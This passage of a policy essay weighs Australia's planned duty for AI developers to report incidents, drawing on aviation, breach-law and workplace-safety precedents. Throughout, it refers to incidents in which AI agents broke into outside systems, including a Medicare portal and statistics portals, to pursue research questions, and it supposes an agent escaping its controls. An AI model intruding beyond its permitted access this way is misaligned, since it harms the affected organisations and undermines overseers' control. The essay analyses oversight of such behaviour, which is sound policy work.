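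Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* reported that several technology executives considered the committee's final report a solid start, provided that its recommendations led to action. The report made more than 40 recommendations, so their approval of it is little evidence of whether they would accept a legal deadline for reporting incidents.

Civil society groups asked for something similar before the Medicare breach. In August 2025, the charity Good Ancestors recommended that the government set up a specialised response to AI incidents. More than 93% of the experts in its survey rated Australia's measures against loss of control of an AI system as inadequate, and large majorities said the same about measures against the other four threats. The survey predates the AI Safety Institute, and the answers show dissatisfaction with the old arrangements more than support for any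 particular remedy.

The Independent Australia opinion article *AI near misses* argues for enough openness about near misses to show what went wrong, who noticed, who acted and whether the fix worked. A company's first notice could cover some of this, but only a later report could show whether the fix had worked.

#### Why compel companies that are willing?

Britain has relied on companies' goodwill for longer than Australia has. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests models with the voluntary cooperation of their developers. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but said that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that action will follow when a company and the government disagree about whether something is safe. The committee listed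 the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten critical gaps in Britain's rules.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a first hearing at which former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Its ten gaps also include insufficient protection for whistleblowers, who could reveal an incident that a company had hidden.

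### Would victims hear sooner?

In the Medicare case they would have, by several weeks. Some evidence from other laws also suggests that earlier warnings reduce harm. Starting in 2003, American states adopted laws in different years requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used that difference in timing to estimate the laws' effect on identity theft reports made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6.1% on average.

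That effect is real but modest. A customer who receives a breach letter has to act on it, for example by cancelling a card or watching a bank account, and many people don't. The laws may also have worked partly by frightening companies into better security, and that effect is hard to separate from the effect of the letters in the study.

A notice from an AI developer could be more useful than a breach letter because it can tell an organisation exactly how an agent got in, so that the organisation's technicians can close that gap to other intruders too. But the comparison with breach laws is weak in one respect, because those laws make a company report an attack on itself, whereas the Australian duty would make a developer report what its own model did to someone else. The developer has more to be embarrassed about, and the victim is less likely to find out independently.

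#### Incidents that nobody has noticed

A company cannot report an incident it has not detected, as the Medicare breach showed. This is the most obvious objection to mandatory reporting, and it is a good reason to require monitoring as well.

But one discovery can lead to others, as the Hugging Face intrusion led OpenAI to the Medicare breach. So far, this has happened mainly within single companies. If a regulator received a report that agents were breaking into statistics portals to answer research questions, it could describe the pattern to all other developers and ask them to look for it, which is easier than looking for anything odd.

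Searching is expensive, however. Information Age reported that OpenAI has been using around 7,000 dedicated chips for its review. A smaller developer could not match that. A duty that penalised late reports but not poor monitoring would also favour companies that didn't look for incidents.

### What would the government learn?

The case for sharing information about near misses comes largely from an air crash. On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

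The United States responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send in confidential accounts of things that went wrong or nearly did. The space agency NASA runs the system, although the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, pays for it. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before anyone else sees a report, and they send alerts about urgent hazards. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

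The scheme has succeeded in attracting reports, receiving roughly 100,000 a year and more than two million in total. It is harder to say how many crashes it has prevented, because flying also became safer for many other reasons. NASA itself cautions that the numbers cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report.

The United Airlines case resembles OpenAI's failure in May 2026 to pass on what one of its teams had seen agents doing. Information can fail to reach competing companies just as it failed to get passed on within OpenAI.

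Other features of the aviation scheme would be hard to copy. A pilot can be anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Most people would have recognised OpenAI in an account of the Medicare breach even with its name removed. Pilots also report their own mistakes to keep their licences, while a company's lawyers usually review the decision to report an AI incident. An aviation expert can read about a misunderstood approach and see at once what went wrong, but nobody may be able to say with confidence why a model broke into a server.

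Australia's own aviation rules, which separate investigation from enforcement, may be a better model for a compulsory scheme. Operators must notify the Australian Transport Safety Bureau immediately of accidents and serious incidents, including cases where an accident nearly happened, and follow up in writing within 72 hours. The bureau investigates to prevent a repeat, while the Civil Aviation Safety Authority enforces the rules. The bureau also runs a confidential voluntary channel for other safety concerns. The government could give the AI Safety Institute the bureau's role of receiving and investigating reports, and give enforcement to the new regulator.

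The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, cited aviation and medicine when it urged the British government to set up an AI incident reporting scheme. It also noted that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems since 2014. That figure shows that AI often fails, but journalists had already found all of those incidents, so it is weaker evidence for mandatory reporting than the Medicare breach, which stayed hidden for months.

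ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system* says the think tank wanted a scheme to coordinate the response to major incidents, investigate their root causes, and spot early signs of larger harm. Australia's announced duty would help with coordination as soon as reports began to arrive. Finding root causes is much harder, since PM&C warned in the Rapid Review that even the companies developing AI do not yet know the full extent of its risks. The government might therefore not learn what caused an incident even if the company reported everything it knew.

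### Would companies become more careful?

A duty to report could make companies safer if they tried harder to avoid incidents they would have to admit to. The best evidence for this comes from publicity about workplace safety, not from confidential reports. In 2009, the American workplace safety agency OSHA began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a set amount. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) isolated the effect of these press releases by comparing employers just above and just below the cut-off, who were otherwise alike. After a press release, other nearby workplaces in the same industry improved their compliance substantially. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement.

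Those employers reacted to what had happened to someone else, which is encouraging for a regulator that oversees only a few companies. But AI incidents already get far more publicity than a fine at a local factory. The Medicare breach was international news without any reporting law, so an official notice might add less.

OpenAI has made changes since its incidents. Kwon told the inquiry that the share of the company's computing power devoted to alignment (work to make models behave as intended) had "substantially increased" to a low double-digit percentage, but he did not give the earlier figure. The increase may have been a response to the incidents, to the publicity about them, or to the difficulty of controlling more capable models, but it could not have been caused by an Australian reporting law.

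The aviation example favours keeping reports confidential, which encourages people to report, while the workplace example favours publicity, which encourages them to behave well. California chose confidentiality for its AI incident reports. Australia could instead divide cases by severity, keeping near misses confidential but naming any company whose model had entered someone else's system, once the victim had repaired the weakness. Companies would know that they could not keep a serious incident secret, but their staff could still report a failed attempt in confidence.

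### Too many reports or too few

A reporting scheme can collect many reports and still fail. England's National Health Service collected more than two million patient safety reports a year through its national system. In *The problem with incident reporting*, Carl Macrae (2016) argued that health services had copied aviation in collecting reports, but not in the investigation and learning that made the reports useful. Staff spent a lot of time filling in forms, and hospitals took a rising number of reports as a sign of success.

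An Australian AI scheme is unlikely to face anything on that scale. The OAIC, which handles data breach notifications from most of the economy, received 1,113 in 2024, up from 893 the year before. If OpenAI had sent the Australian government a separate report for each of the 100 or so organisations it has notified worldwide, the total would have been slightly more than the OAIC's 2024 average of about 93 notifications a month. These reports would probably take longer to understand, but a small team could read them all.

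The number of reports would become unmanageable only if the law covered every instance of misaligned behaviour. Australia is more likely to set the threshold too high, as California did. That mistake would also be harder to detect, because officials would not know which incidents were going unreported. If they received too many reports, the regulator could narrow its guidance.

### Could Australia enforce the duty against foreign companies?

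The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most frontier AI models. Australia is in the same position. Its regulator could not search an office in San Francisco and would often depend on the company under investigation for evidence.

British ministers have used this as an argument against acting alone. In early December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected mandatory independent testing of frontier models, warning that British rules could restrict access to technology from overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The argument is much weaker against reporting, because testing can delay a product, whereas reporting an incident takes a few hours. But the Australian plan also includes independent evaluation. A company that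 disliked the evaluations might leave or withhold its best models, and the reporting duty would then cover fewer models.

The large American developers have not left the EU, where they already face a reporting duty and large potential fines. Australia is a smaller market and has less bargaining power, though OpenAI's data centre project near Sydney gives it some.

Australia has also enforced a duty to provide information against a foreign technology company. In 2023, its online safety regulator fined X, formerly Twitter, A$610,500 for failing to properly answer questions about how it dealt with child sexual abuse material. X argued that it had no duty to answer because the notice had gone to Twitter before the two companies merged. The Federal Court rejected that argument in 2024, and X lost its appeal in July 2025. It took almost two years to establish that the law applied. The regulator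 knew what to ask about in that case, but it might not know that an unreported AI incident had happened.

The duty would be even harder to enforce against developers with no Australian business. The British committee points out that Chinese companies increasingly release their models' weights openly, which makes the models easy to adopt and difficult to control. Such a company might have many Australian users but no Australian customers, staff or assets, so a fine would have little effect on it. This is a serious gap, but it does not make the duty pointless, because the incidents that prompted it came from a company that does business in Australia and says it would comply.

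### One incident, several governments

A frontier AI company may soon have to report the same incident to the Australian government, the EU and several American states. Reporting requirements have already multiplied in cyber security, where the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements in effect in 2023, run by 22 agencies. During an attack, filling in these reports could take some of a company's best security staff away from responding to it.

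Duplicate reporting is still a small problem for AI, and some of the overlap is necessary because each government needs some way to learn about events that affect its own people.

A shared form would remove much of the remaining work. It could be based on the OECD's 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that a company could write one account and send it to several regulators. Regulators would find it harder to agree on deadlines or definitions. If Australia wanted a report within 72 hours and the EU within five days, a company could meet the earlier deadline for both. But even with a shared form, it would still have to check whether each regulator required a report, since Australia might count near misses as incidents and the EU might not.

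Governments, including Australia's, have started to work on common standards. The British committee has called for evidence on how the United Kingdom could secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027. The United Kingdom will hold the presidency of the G20 that year, and Australia is a member of the group, which is made up of large economies. Members of a convention could agree to pass on reports that affect one another, which would help Australia with developers it cannot reach. But such negotiations often take years, and Australia has little reason to delay its own bill for them, especially if the regulator can later change the form by updating a standard.

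### Can the government act on what it receives?

OpenAI's email took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, which is a fair reason to doubt that mandatory reporting would achieve what Australia wants. ITPro reported that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found a similar weakness in Britain, warning that the responsible ministry lacked a central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents.

The government would also need people who can understand the reports. The British committee says that a government cannot manage AI safety unless it recruits people with the right skills, and such people are scarce and well paid at the companies they would be overseeing. Placing independent experts inside those companies, as Australia's parliamentary committee suggested, could help, because they would already know how a developer's systems work when an incident happened and could tell the regulator which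 questions to ask.

If an incident is still going on, the regulator may need to stop it as well as understand it. The British committee lists the lack of incident reporting and the lack of a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment as separate gaps. The Australian announcement, as news outlets described it, mentions penalties but not a power to stop a model. If a developer reported that an agent had escaped its controls and said it planned to keep the model running, the regulator might only be able to warn the developer about a fine. That may be enough if the agent is in a statistics portal, but if it is in a hospital's systems, officials would want the power to order the company to shut it down immediately.

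The government could test its readiness without waiting for Parliament. It could send its own agencies a realistic mock incident report late on a Friday and time how long the report takes to reach someone who can decide what to do.
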